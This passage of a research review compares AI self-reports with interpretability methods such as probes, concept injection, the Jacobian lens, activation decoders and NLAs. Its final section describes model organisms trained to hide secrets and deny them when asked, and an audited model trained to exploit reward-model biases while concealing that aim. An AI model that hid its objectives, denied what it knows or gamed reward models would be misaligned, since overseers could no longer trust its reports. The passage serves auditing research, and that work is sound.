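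Even a strong steering effect would be compatible with a rating that says almost nothing about the earlier state. A simple model shows why:

state after the question = a × state before the question + effect of the question

rating = b × state after the question + other influences

Here, a is the effect of the earlier state on the state after the question, and b is the effect of that later state on the rating. Steering can change the later state directly, so it tests whether b differs from zero. A rating measures the earlier state only if a × b is large enough to distinguish from other influences on the rating. If a is close to zero, steering can change the rating a lot even though the earlier state barely affects it.

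The shift of 3.1 standard deviations could occur even if a were large, because a question that added the same amount to every score would leave the happiest conversations with the highest scores. The change in the ordering is stronger evidence that a is small. The probe scores had a median correlation of 0.50 across consecutive replies with no rating question between them, but only 0.12 between the readings with and without the rating question.

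A probe that explains 13.6% of the variance in a rating has a correlation of about 0.37 with it. If the state without the question could affect the rating only through the state after the question, its correlation with the rating would be roughly 0.37 × 0.12 = 0.04, which is 0.2% of the variance. In principle, the model's attention layers can also use the earlier tokens directly while it answers, but Martorell and Bianchi looked for signs of this and found no strong evidence.

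The 13.6% may be too high. The model chooses its digit from the same activations that the probe reads after the question, so the probe may partly be detecting the number the model is about to give. A study that reads the probe only at that point would make self-reports look more accurate than they are. Martorell and Bianchi note that earlier comparisons read it only there, including Anthropic's own for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which found at most moderate correlations.

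The ratings also did little to distinguish one state from another. Each rating was most strongly linked to its own probe in only 9 of 32 cases, compared with the 8 expected from picking one of the four probes at random. A more sensitive test found that ratings were linked slightly more strongly to the matching probe, but there were large exceptions. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's happiness ratings followed the interest probe (0.77) far more closely than the wellbeing probe (0.10). Overlap between the probes explains little of this. The four ratings tended to rise and fall together even though the probe scores did not, as would happen if a model tended to give higher numbers at some points than at others, whichever state it was rating.

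Changing whom the question was about made little difference either. A model's rating of itself was associated almost as strongly with its rating of the user (0.27 to 0.38) as with its rating of "the assistant" in the third person (0.31 to 0.44). For focus, the association with its rating of the user was stronger. Much of what the model reports may therefore reflect the mood of the conversation.

Larger models were better at distinguishing themselves from the user, and the question changed their probe scores slightly less. But their ratings followed the earlier state no more closely and were no more specific to the right probe. Extending this trend to commercial models would be risky because they may have far more than 27 billion parameters. The study is also limited by its use of one wording per state, compressed models, and answers without written reasoning.

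### Stated confidence

Confidence is easier to check than a mood because the model's answer is either right or wrong. A researcher can ask a model how sure it is, fit a probe that predicts from its activations whether the answer will be correct, and score both against the outcome.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and reports 90% confidence every time. Its stated confidence is 30 points too high on average, and has an AUROC of 0.5 because a constant can't separate right answers from wrong ones. If a probe of the model's activations reaches an AUROC of 0.8 on the same answers, the activations contain information about correctness that is missing from the stated confidence.

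When a probe predicts errors in answers for which a model reports high confidence, it may only be detecting something that correlates with mistakes, so the result wouldn't be evidence of internal doubt. For example, if the model is bad at dates, a probe that detects questions about dates will predict many of its errors, even if nothing in the model represents those answers as doubtful. The self-report and the probe then measure different things, and neither is wrong about the model's internal confidence.

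Steering could help separate these possibilities. If moving the activations along the probe's direction changes the stated number, the model uses that direction when it reports its confidence. If it changes only how often the model declines to answer, the model uses the information to decide whether to answer but not to report its confidence. As with the mood ratings, researchers should also apply the probe to activations from before they ask the model about its confidence.

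### Reports of injected concepts

Researchers can avoid the problem of an unknown state by creating the state themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the vector for a known concept to a model's activations and measured how this changed the model's reports about its own state. In some scenarios, models detected the injected concept and named it correctly. Since the concept appears nowhere in the text, the information needed to name it must come from the model's activations.

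Later researchers questioned how much such a report shows. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) summarises two objections. Singh and colleagues argued that the models may only be detecting that something is abnormal. Hahami and colleagues found that when a model is asked only whether anything has changed, part of the injection's effect is to make it more likely to say yes to any question.

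Zou and colleagues designed a task in which saying yes more often doesn't help. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The researchers inject a concept vector at one of them or at none, and the model has to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use its own writing as a clue and no second model has to judge the result. These are the averages over six ways of labelling the tokens:

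| Model | Names the right token after an injection | Says "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten tokens would give 10%. Injecting random directions of the same size gave results below chance, so the models weren't just reacting to the size of the disturbance. But the results depended heavily on the format. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" on only 13% of the prompts without an injection. Zou and colleagues had also chosen the injection strength and the 300 concepts that worked best in preliminary tests. The scores therefore reflect favourable conditions, and an ordinary concept would probably be harder to locate.

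To find out how the models produce these reports, Zou and colleagues studied attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each move information between tokens. They swapped the outputs of selected heads between runs with and without an injection and found two groups with different roles.

**Gate heads** affect whether the model reports a change at all. The researchers picked 32 of them in the middle layers of each model, about 3% to 4% of its heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection made the model more likely to say "none". Using outputs from a run with an injection made it report a position when nothing had been injected.

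Router heads are attention heads that affect which position a model reports. Each model has only one or two, all in a single later layer. After an injection, they attend more to the token that follows the affected one. When the researchers redirected that attention to a different candidate, the models most often named the new position, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

When the gate heads carried the signal from an injection at one position and the router heads carried the signal from an injection at another, the model usually named the router heads' position. But when the gate heads behaved as they would without an injection, the model tended to say "none", even if the router heads still carried a position. A probe on the router heads' output could presumably find the right token in such a run.

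A model can therefore deny a change while still containing information about where it happened. Ferrara's models, which failed to name an injected pain state that a probe could detect, may have had a similar problem. This comparison is speculative because Ferrara's task required the models to name the kind of state, while Zou and colleagues' task requires only a position. A model could correctly answer "6" without any information about whether someone injected "ocean" or "justice".

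Zou and colleagues count anomaly detection as introspective access, not as a rival explanation, if the report depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on the text, and is more than a direct translation of the injected vector into an answer. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. For comparing methods, the content of the report matters more, and "something changed at token 6" gives much less information than a probe for the concept could.

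### The Jacobian lens

A probe can use any pattern in a model's activations, but the model may be able to report only some of these patterns. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the reportable ones, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a method they call the Jacobian lens (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either now or later. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case, it records how much each number in the final layer's activations would change if each number in a middle-layer activation h changed slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over token positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer:

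J = average of (change in a final-layer activation at this token or a later one ÷ change in h)

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J·h))

The second line applies the model's usual last step to J·h. Norm rescales the numbers, W_U gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words. The older logit lens does the same without J, which amounts to assuming that middle layers already use the final layer's format.

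Averaging over many prompts separates the words that a pattern of activity generally makes more likely from its effects in one particular sentence. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", activity that represents a spider makes the model more likely to output "8". In most other texts, the same activity would make "spider" more likely but not "8", so the average should keep the link to "spider" and lose most of the link to "8". The lens does show "spider" in the middle layers here, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model output "6".

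Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues call everything that a combination of a few of these directions can express, usually no more than 25, the J-space. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of its variance.

The researchers tested whether the model's reports draw on this small part. For each of many concepts, they made a vector without using the lens, by asking the model to talk about the concept and recording its activations just before it replied. They then split each vector into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. In one experiment, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Just before the model answered, the researchers swapped the chosen item for another, using one part of the vectors at a time and scaling every change to the same size.

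| What the researchers exchanged | Share of the concept vector's variance | New item among the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions for the two words | not applicable | 88% |
| The part of the concept vectors inside the J-space | 6–7% | 59% |
| The remainder | about 93% | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to have worked through the J-space, since the effect of the remainder fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-space values at their original levels. They found a similar pattern when they injected concepts and asked the model what it had noticed. Injecting the part inside the J-space produced reports nearly as often as injecting the lens's own directions, while the remainder produced few, even at several times the strength.

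As in Zou and colleagues' study, these reports depended on a few attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that did most to carry J-space content from one token to another. Switching them off cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, but switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not reduce it.

A model can sometimes report information from the other 93%, because it can move that information into the J-space to answer a question. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of fixed width, it breaks its lines in about the right place, so it must be keeping track of their length. Yet no numbers appear in the lens, and swapping the forties for the sixties there doesn't move the line break. When the prompt includes a question about the length of the lines, numbers appear in the lens as the model reads the same passage, and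 it answers "46". The same swap now changes its answer to "65".

A word can also appear in the lens without affecting what the model does. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish after the replacement. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of this work for general readers, compares this with the way people speak grammatically without thinking about grammar.

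### Where reports and probes should agree

These findings suggest that agreement between a self-report and a probe should depend on where the information is when the question arrives.

Self-reports and probes should mostly agree about concepts that are already in the J-space, which would include the intermediate steps of a reasoning problem or a planned rhyme. Gurnee and colleagues found the word "fight" in the J-space before the model had written the line that ended with it.

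If the model uses the information only in automatic processing, a probe may find it in activations the model can't readily report from. The model may still answer correctly, as it did with the line length, but only because the question brought the information into a reportable form. The probe and the report then agree about the fact, but the report comes from a state that didn't exist before the question.

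If the question doesn't prompt the model to bring in the information, a probe will detect it but the model won't report it. Gurnee and colleagues mention a possible example from Bogdan and Lindsey, in which a model stored names and traits in one format for the person under discussion and in another for people mentioned earlier. The model could use only the first format to answer explicit questions.

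The mood ratings would fit the second or third of these patterns, but nobody can tell which from the published results. One way to find out would be to split each mood probe the way Gurnee and colleagues split their concept vectors. If the rating followed only the part inside the J-space, while most of the probe's score came from the rest, this account would predict the weak link between the rating and the score. The two studies also used different models. Martorell and Bianchi's were small and open, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether smaller models have an equally rich J-space.

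When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest J-space directions while Claude described its own experience, Claude wrote fluently but in a flatter, more mechanical style. Its descriptions of other people's experiences became flatter in the same way, so the J-space seems to support language about experience in general. Martorell and Bianchi found a suggestive parallel in the ratings, which were nearly as closely linked to the model's view of the user as to its view of the assistant.

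The reportable part of the model might be less remarkable than it looks, partly because of the method used to find it. The lens selects directions for their average effect on the model's output, so we would expect them to drive its reports. Gurnee and colleagues accept that some connection follows from the construction. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long argue that the directions' wide influence inside the model could also follow from how the lens selects them. They add that the directions might work through separate mechanisms that have little else in common. They still consider it significant that the same directions also contribute to reasoning.

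The selection effect is a good reason not to take the 6–7% literally. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it may miss a concept such as "sheepdog", which can take several tokens. Some of the remainder could therefore be reportable. That part must be small for the concepts in the exchange experiment, because exchanging the remainder almost never changed the answer. But it could be larger for a state with no simple name, such as a vague suspicion that a conversation is a test.

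The other explanation, suggested by Gurnee and colleagues, is that a language model may keep its working concepts in a form close to words because it learns from text and can act only by producing text. Later layers could then use these concepts with little translation. If this is right, a model can report the concepts because it was already using them to produce text, and doing so doesn't require a separate ability to observe itself.

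This would change what a correct report says about the model's self-knowledge, but not where reports and probes should agree. It also leads to a testable prediction. Gurnee and colleagues expect that language models able to generate images could also develop a visual part of the workspace. A probe might find content there that the model could draw more accurately than describe.

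## Whether the answer comes from the activation, the text or the decoder's own knowledge

A target model reads "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and a decoder that receives only the resulting activations answers that the monetary unit is the New Zealand dollar. The answer gets the same score whether the target model retrieved that fact while reading, or the activations carried little more than the words "New Zealand" and the decoder added the dollar from its own knowledge.

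The usual control is a text-only baseline, an ordinary language model that gets the same text and question but no activations. If it does as well as the decoder, the benchmark can't show that the decoder reveals anything beyond the text. The decoder must still be using the activations, since it has no other way to find out, for example, which country the text mentioned. But it would have done just as well if the activations had held only a copy of the text.

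### Benchmarks that a reader of the text can solve

Millicent Li and colleagues ran this control in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, on questions that earlier papers had used to show that decoders work. The questions covered six relations, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport and the company behind a product. Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B each served as both target and decoder, and the baseline was the same model with the text and question in its prompt. These are the average scores:

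| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| LatentQA decoder | 64% | 61% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

The averages combine tasks with different results. With Llama, the LatentQA decoder beat the baseline by 7 or 8 points on athletes' positions and sports, but scored 13 points below it on the country a dish comes from. Patchscopes did worst, even though it produced a separate answer for every layer at which the activation could be inserted and got credit if any of them was right.

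Li's team then tested whether a decoder could be working from recovered text. They trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the original text from Llama's layer-15 activations, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. With activations from every token, this method also averaged 64%. With a single activation, the reconstructions were poorer and the method matched Patchscopes on only about half of the relations. The experiment shows that rebuilding the text would be enough to reach the decoders' scores, but not that decoders do this internally.

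### Whose knowledge the decoder reports

To separate the target's knowledge from the decoder's, Li's team taught the target facts the decoder had never seen. They invented 72 people, gave each a country and five favourites (food, drink, music, sport and board game), and trained the target on 500 biographies and interviews per person. The target was then given only "My name is" and a name, and the decoder had to supply that person's attributes.

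There were three versions of the facts. In the first, they fit the name, so that Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, the researchers shuffled them among the people. In the third, the names and most of the facts were made up, such as a country called Veloria and a sport called Zephyrball. Here are the results for the country, with Llama:

| Facts the target had learned | Facts used for scoring | Text only | LatentQA decoder |
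|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | Same | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled | Same | 2% | 3% |
| Shuffled | Those that fit the name | not given | 94% |
| Made up | Same | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, which is the most informative, the decoder named the country that the name Mohammad Aziz suggests, even though the target had learned that he came from somewhere else. The decoder got the name from the activations and supplied the country from its own knowledge.

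The first row shows that beating a text-only baseline does not establish that a decoder has access to the target's knowledge. The decoder scored twice as high as the baseline, and with Ministral the gap was 100% to 3%, but Ministral's decoder fell to 1% on the shuffled facts. The baseline had done badly because chat models tend to refuse or ramble, and an answer counted only if it came within 20 tokens. So a decoder may beat the baseline only because it is better at answering in the expected format.

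Li's team also tested the reverse case, using a decoder that had learned the made-up facts to read a target that hadn't. A faithful decoder should have scored zero. The LatentQA decoder was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but it could not have got the facts from the target.

The decoder's answer can also come from the question. When the prompt about the New Zealand coin included the claim that the currency "must be" the shekel, the decoder's answer was the shekel.

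The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence against the decoder than they seem. The target had learned many of the made-up facts, since it could complete 50% to 92% of them when prompted directly. But a model doesn't have to retrieve someone's favourite sport to process "My name is", so the fact may have stayed in its weights and never reached the activation. In a related experiment with at most ten options per attribute, a linear probe averaged only about 25% on people it hadn't been fitted on. If the fact was missing from the activation, the decoder could not have read it there, but answering "Pakistan" anyway was a failure whatever the activation held.

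### Which later decoders have faced the control

Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled test for activation oracles, using 100 people so that a name gave little help. On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained copy of the target to about 14% for the full oracle. With Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, though the amount of training made no clear difference. The oracles therefore recovered a little information that the text didn't contain. How much they could have recovered is again uncertain, because the target models' knowledge may have been fragile to begin with. The models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but were close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

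Bauer and colleagues call the underlying problem text inversion and designed AObench to resist it. In their experiments, oracles beat a reader of the text in one comparison and roughly tied with it in another. The team adds that in many, but not all, settings, an investigator could learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

Other comparisons leave the question open. Zhao and colleagues scored decoders on how well they recovered facts contained in the text, so a reader of the text would get nearly everything right. The same is probably true of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA tests with known inputs. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, predicting how a model would respond to an edited prompt, which the text doesn't settle. It found that oracles, NLAs and SAEs all did no better than a reader of the transcript.

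### The latent-knowledge test

The best evidence that an NLA can beat the text comes from Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They looked for information that a model's activations carry but that the model can't or won't state when asked. They chose three facts about a text that should help a model predict the next word, but that its training as an assistant probably never taught it to name:

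- **The author's age.** 901 blog posts, in three age groups.
- **The historical period.** 996 prose excerpts written between 1700 and 1920, in three eras.
- **The author's native language.** 849 English essays by speakers of nine languages.

They removed any document that gave the answer away. Qwen3-8B then tried to identify each fact, once from the document and once from an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's own activations at four to eight random points in that document. They repeated this with 32 wordings of the question. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document.

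This result is stronger evidence than a high score alone would be. The same model answered the questions in both conditions, so the NLA's advantage didn't come from a better answering model. Because the questions were worded in many ways, a single badly phrased question is unlikely to explain the difference. The verbalizer never receives the document, so anything its descriptions revealed about a particular author must have come through the activations. An investigator who could only use Qwen3-8B would therefore learn things from the NLA that they couldn't learn by asking the model.

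It is less clear that Qwen had worked out these facts itself. An essay by a Japanese speaker may leave out articles in a characteristic way. The activations could carry traces of these omissions, and the verbalizer could infer from them that the writer speaks Japanese. It could have learned to do this during its warm start, when it imitated notes by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger reader, on what matters in a text. But its scores then rose sharply in the second stage of training, which doesn't use the notes, so imitation can't be the whole explanation.

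The NLA also had more attempts, because Bazzani and Mossing sampled eight descriptions at each point and gave Qwen at least 32 per document. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained to write the same kind of notes from the text would be a useful extra control. If its notes helped as much as the NLA's, the benefit would come mostly from learning to take notes rather than from access to activations. A linear probe for native language, fitted to the same activations, would help show whether the verbalizer had to do any inference.

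Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen when it read only the documents, although it found age harder to infer than the other two attributes. The text therefore contained the facts for a reader good enough to notice them. The NLA passes the text-only control when Qwen is the reader but fails it when Opus is. Opus is the better choice for finding out an author's native language, but its answer doesn't show whether Qwen's activations reflect that language, which is the more interesting question for an audit of Qwen.

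The result probably won't carry over to stronger models without new questions. Bazzani and Mossing say the test needs facts the audited model can't reliably report, and a model as capable as Opus 4.8 can already report most of the facts in the current questions.

### The same controls for self-reports

A model's statement about itself can also come from its input text. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined two experiments that seemed to show models reading their own activations. In the first, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, showed the model labelled examples, and had it label new sentences. Singh's team fitted simple classifiers to the input embeddings, the numbers a model looks up for each token before any layer has run. These classifiers matched or beat Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B at the task.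 When the team sorted the sentences by an arbitrary direction in the activations that had no link to their meaning, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label.

In the second experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave the model a prompt that contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its activations favoured the original fact. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 48%. A classifier that received only the embeddings for "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 57% respectively.

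These controls work because the answer could be recovered from the input. Answering a question such as "What would you say if someone asked you this?" also requires knowing how the particular model behaves. Researchers therefore train a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model still predicts its own behavior better than the second does, it seems to have privileged access, meaning it can use information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence cannot.

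Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character, and trained GPT-4o to predict the same properties from the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. They then swapped the roles so that a general difference in ability couldn't explain the result. Belinda Li and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between copies of the target model and other models, training them to explain the target using the results of interpretability procedures.

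| What the models predicted | Trained on itself | Different model, trained on the same facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B's answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Whether Llama 3.1 70B would give in to pressure | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's features, similarity out of 100 | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Effect of patching Qwen3-8B's activations | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
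| Effect of deleting a hint from Qwen3-8B's prompt | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |

More data would probably not have closed the gap in the first row, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. After GPT-4o had learned to predict itself, Binder's team changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, so they didn't come only from memorised facts about itself.

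The advantage almost vanished for GPT-3.5, at 0.8 points. There was no advantage in predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure, such as when a user asks "Are you sure?". Models also did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. This fits Binder's suggestion that the model runs the prompt internally, which is feasible for a word or two but not for a whole story.

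### Shared representations or introspection

Singh's team accept that such results can show privileged access, but they deny that privileged access amounts to introspection. Introspection in their strong sense also requires the model to represent something about its own processing, for example that an answer was a guess. A model that works out what it would say and then reports the second character has only done its ordinary processing and reported part of the result. They point out that every task a language model performs uses its internal states, and nobody thinks a model introspects when it classifies the sentiment of a review.

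Their more specific objection to models that explain activations is that a copy of the target will tend to do better because of its architecture. The copy's layers already use the format of the target's activations, while a different model has to learn to translate them.

Belinda Li's own results on feature descriptions support this. Similarity to the target helped a model describe the target's features, and being the target added little. Llama-3-8B and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, both close relatives of the target, described its features about as well as the target did (77.0 and 77.1). The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9 when it had to learn to translate the target's activations from scratch, but 74.1 when the researchers first trained a linear map between the two models' activations. That map also improved its score 2.7-fold on whole activations, which none of the explainers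 had been trained on. A decoder can also learn to translate another model's activations quite well. After further training by Zhao's team, a small Qwen decoder recovered information from a different model's activations slightly better than Llama-3.1-8B recovered it from its own.

The best counterevidence is in the last row of the table, which shows the largest gap, 25 points. In this task, the explainers predict whether deleting "Hint: B" would change the answer. Both receive the same text, and the researchers insert no activation, so a shared format for activations can't directly explain the gap.

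Singh's team could answer that Qwen3-8B simply works out what it would choose without the hint. That is probably right, and by their definition it isn't introspection. Even so, a trained self-report can contain information about a model that another model didn't get from the same training data. This is what matters for comparing methods, and whether to call it introspection is mostly a question of terminology.

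Part of Qwen3-8B's 25-point advantage in the hint task may reflect how good the outside model, Llama-3.1-8B, is at the task. The two models are similar in size. In Binder's similar task on giving in to pressure, the outside model was GPT-4o, which was stronger than its target, and the advantage disappeared. Training a stronger outside model on the same hint experiments would settle whether the choice of model matters here.

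Studies without this kind of training also disagree. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers helped others predict their behaviour more than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer, even stronger models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found the opposite for predictions of how often a model would behave in a certain way. Given a record of a model's past behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4's predictions correlated with the measured rates at 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the model's own predictions. Models also did no better with their own record than with another model's. When *Would this change your answer?* trained models to predict the effects of edits to real users' prompts, those trained on another model's behaviour did as well as those trained on their own.

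A model's advantage over an outsider is clearest when it can find the answer by briefly doing, internally, what the question asks about. The advantage tends to disappear when the question is about a general tendency, which an outsider can learn from a record of the model's behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* doesn't fit neatly into either group, because an explanation can convey both a specific reason and a general habit.

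## Tests on models with planted secrets

Researchers train a model, called a model organism, to hold a secret that its prompts don't state. This helps to show whether a method gets its information from the model's activations or from the text. They check that the model acts on the secret, and train it to deny the secret when asked. They then give each method to an investigator who doesn't know the secret, and count how often the investigator finds it.

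### Secret words, coded instructions and the user's gender

The best-known models with planted secrets are the taboo models, named after the party game, which give hints about a word without ever writing it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) applied the logit lens to one whose word was "smile". In the lens's output, the probability of "smile" peaked at around layers 30 to 37 while the model gave hints.

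Some of the same researchers then ran a broader comparison. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models with three kinds of secret:

- **A word.** Versions of Gemma 2 9B give hints about "gold", "moon" or "flag". The word appears nowhere in the training data, so the model has to infer it from examples of hints.
- **A coded instruction.** A version of Llama 3.3 70B receives an instruction such as "deliver your message as a telegram" in Base64, a simple code. It follows the instruction but won't reveal it.
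- **The user's gender.** Versions of Gemma 2 9B answer every question as if the user were a woman, or a man, but deny knowing which.

A smaller language model, the auditor, had to guess the secret from one exchange with the model being tested and the output of one method. It was told what kind of secret to look for. In the harder version, the user demanded the secret outright and the tested model usually refused. The table gives the scores for that version, with Karvonen and colleagues' results for activation oracles in the last row.

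| What the auditor received besides the exchange | Word | Coded instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| Top words from the logit lens | 4% | 21% | 66% |
| Words whose embeddings are closest to the activation | 3% | 52% | 58% |
| SAE features, as written descriptions | 1% | 26% | 87% |
| SAE features, as their closest words | 3% | 42% | 61% |
| Answers sampled with noise added to the activations | 1% | 17% | 57% |
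| The model's continuation of "My secret is:" | 4% | 96% | 95% |
| The user's next message, as written by the model | 7% | 97% | 98% |
| No auditor: an activation oracle's answer | 21% | 59% | matched or beat the best prompting method |

The figures for the coded instruction measure how close the guess came in meaning, and the auditor's score is the best of five guesses.

Two prompting tricks did best on the coded instruction and nearly always revealed the user's gender. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer and let it continue. In the other, they had the model write the user's side of the conversation. One explanation is that models learn secrecy mainly as part of the assistant's role, so it weakens when they write as someone else. Both tricks use only text, like an ordinary self-report, and they drew correct statements from models that denied the same facts when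 asked directly. A denial therefore shows only how a model answers one kind of question.

No activation-based method was best for every secret. The two SAE rows are the clearest example, because they present the same features in different ways. Written descriptions worked much better for gender, and lists of words worked better for the coded instruction. An investigator who tried only one format could easily misjudge what the SAE had found.

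The low scores for the secret word have a different cause. A model can refuse to name a word without using the word internally, so the activations may contain little for any method to find. When the user asked for a hint instead, the auditor guessed the word from the hint alone 42% of the time. Adding output from the logit lens, the closest embeddings or the SAE features' closest words raised this to 84% or 85%. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor the same kinds of output from an ordinary Gemma, and the auditor's accuracy fell to between 9% and 30%. So the three methods were almost equally useful when the model was using its secret, though they may have succeeded on different items.

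The oracle's 21% compares well with these figures, but the comparison is not quite like for like. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 taboo models but took the other methods' scores from the earlier study, which averaged over three words. Their oracle answered the question itself, while the other methods relied on a small auditor to interpret lists of words. The team also wrote two questions for each task and kept the one that did better on separate validation prompts.

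### Reading the difference between two models

An investigator who also has the original model can look for what fine-tuning changed. Both models read the same text, and the investigator subtracts one activation from the other at the same layer and token:

difference = activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the original model

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave such differences to the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models. These NLAs had learned to describe only whole activations, so the researchers first tested whether they could handle arithmetic on activations, using analogies such as "king − man + woman", for which the expected answer is "queen". When the researchers read the activations at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected word,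 and almost none mentioned the subtracted one.

The NLAs also produced the secret word for most of the taboo models. Since an NLA might produce a common word by chance, the researchers checked how often each word appeared for models hiding other words. "Book", and to a lesser extent "song", appeared for all the models, so successes on those words mean little. Most of the other words appeared mainly for the models that hid them.

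The NLAs found the secret word most often at tokens before the user's message. At tokens inside the message, they usually found it less than 30% of the time. Activations before the message can't depend on its content, so the word was already in the fine-tuned model's activations before the conversation began. This is convenient for an audit, but a suspicion that a particular conversation is a test would be different, because it can't form until the model has read some of that conversation.

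At tokens where the descriptions named the secret word, they rarely mentioned hints or secrecy, and vice versa, except in the smaller Gemma model. The researchers then trained the Qwen2.5-7B NLA further, with a bonus for naming the secret word. For words it had not trained on, the share of descriptions naming the right one rose from 9% to 36%, while mentions of secrecy became less common. The taboo models had not changed, so the shift came entirely from what the NLA's training rewarded.

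It is easy to score whether a method names a word. A harder test used three versions of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on harmful advice. An AI agent read each method's output and wrote a hypothesis about the training, and a grader scored the hypothesis from 1 to 5. A score of 2 means that the agent got the topic roughly right, and 4 means that it also recognised the training as unsafe. The activation difference lens in the table combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering.

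| Fine-tuned on | Activation difference lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Conversation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.2 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Dangerous advice on extreme sports | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The oracle did best on the financial model and little better than conversation on the medical one. The NLA's descriptions usually opened with a label for the genre and format, such as a blog-style tone, and mentioned the harmful topic only in passing, if at all. The agent mistook the recurring labels for the main finding. Some of the NLA's poorer performance therefore came from the step after decoding, when the agent, a separate model, had to decide which parts of the text mattered.

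### An audit of a model with a hidden aim

Anthropic had earlier set a more realistic problem than finding a single secret word. Four teams of researchers investigated a model without knowing how it had been trained, and three discovered its hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an AI agent as the investigator and a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target.

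The target's hidden aim was to please reward models, the models that score answers during training. It first learned from invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a bias toward recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as a bias against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

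The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the target. Depending on the experiment, it could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the target's training data. To win, it had to find the root cause of the target's odd habits, not just list them. The cause was that the target had learned that these habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

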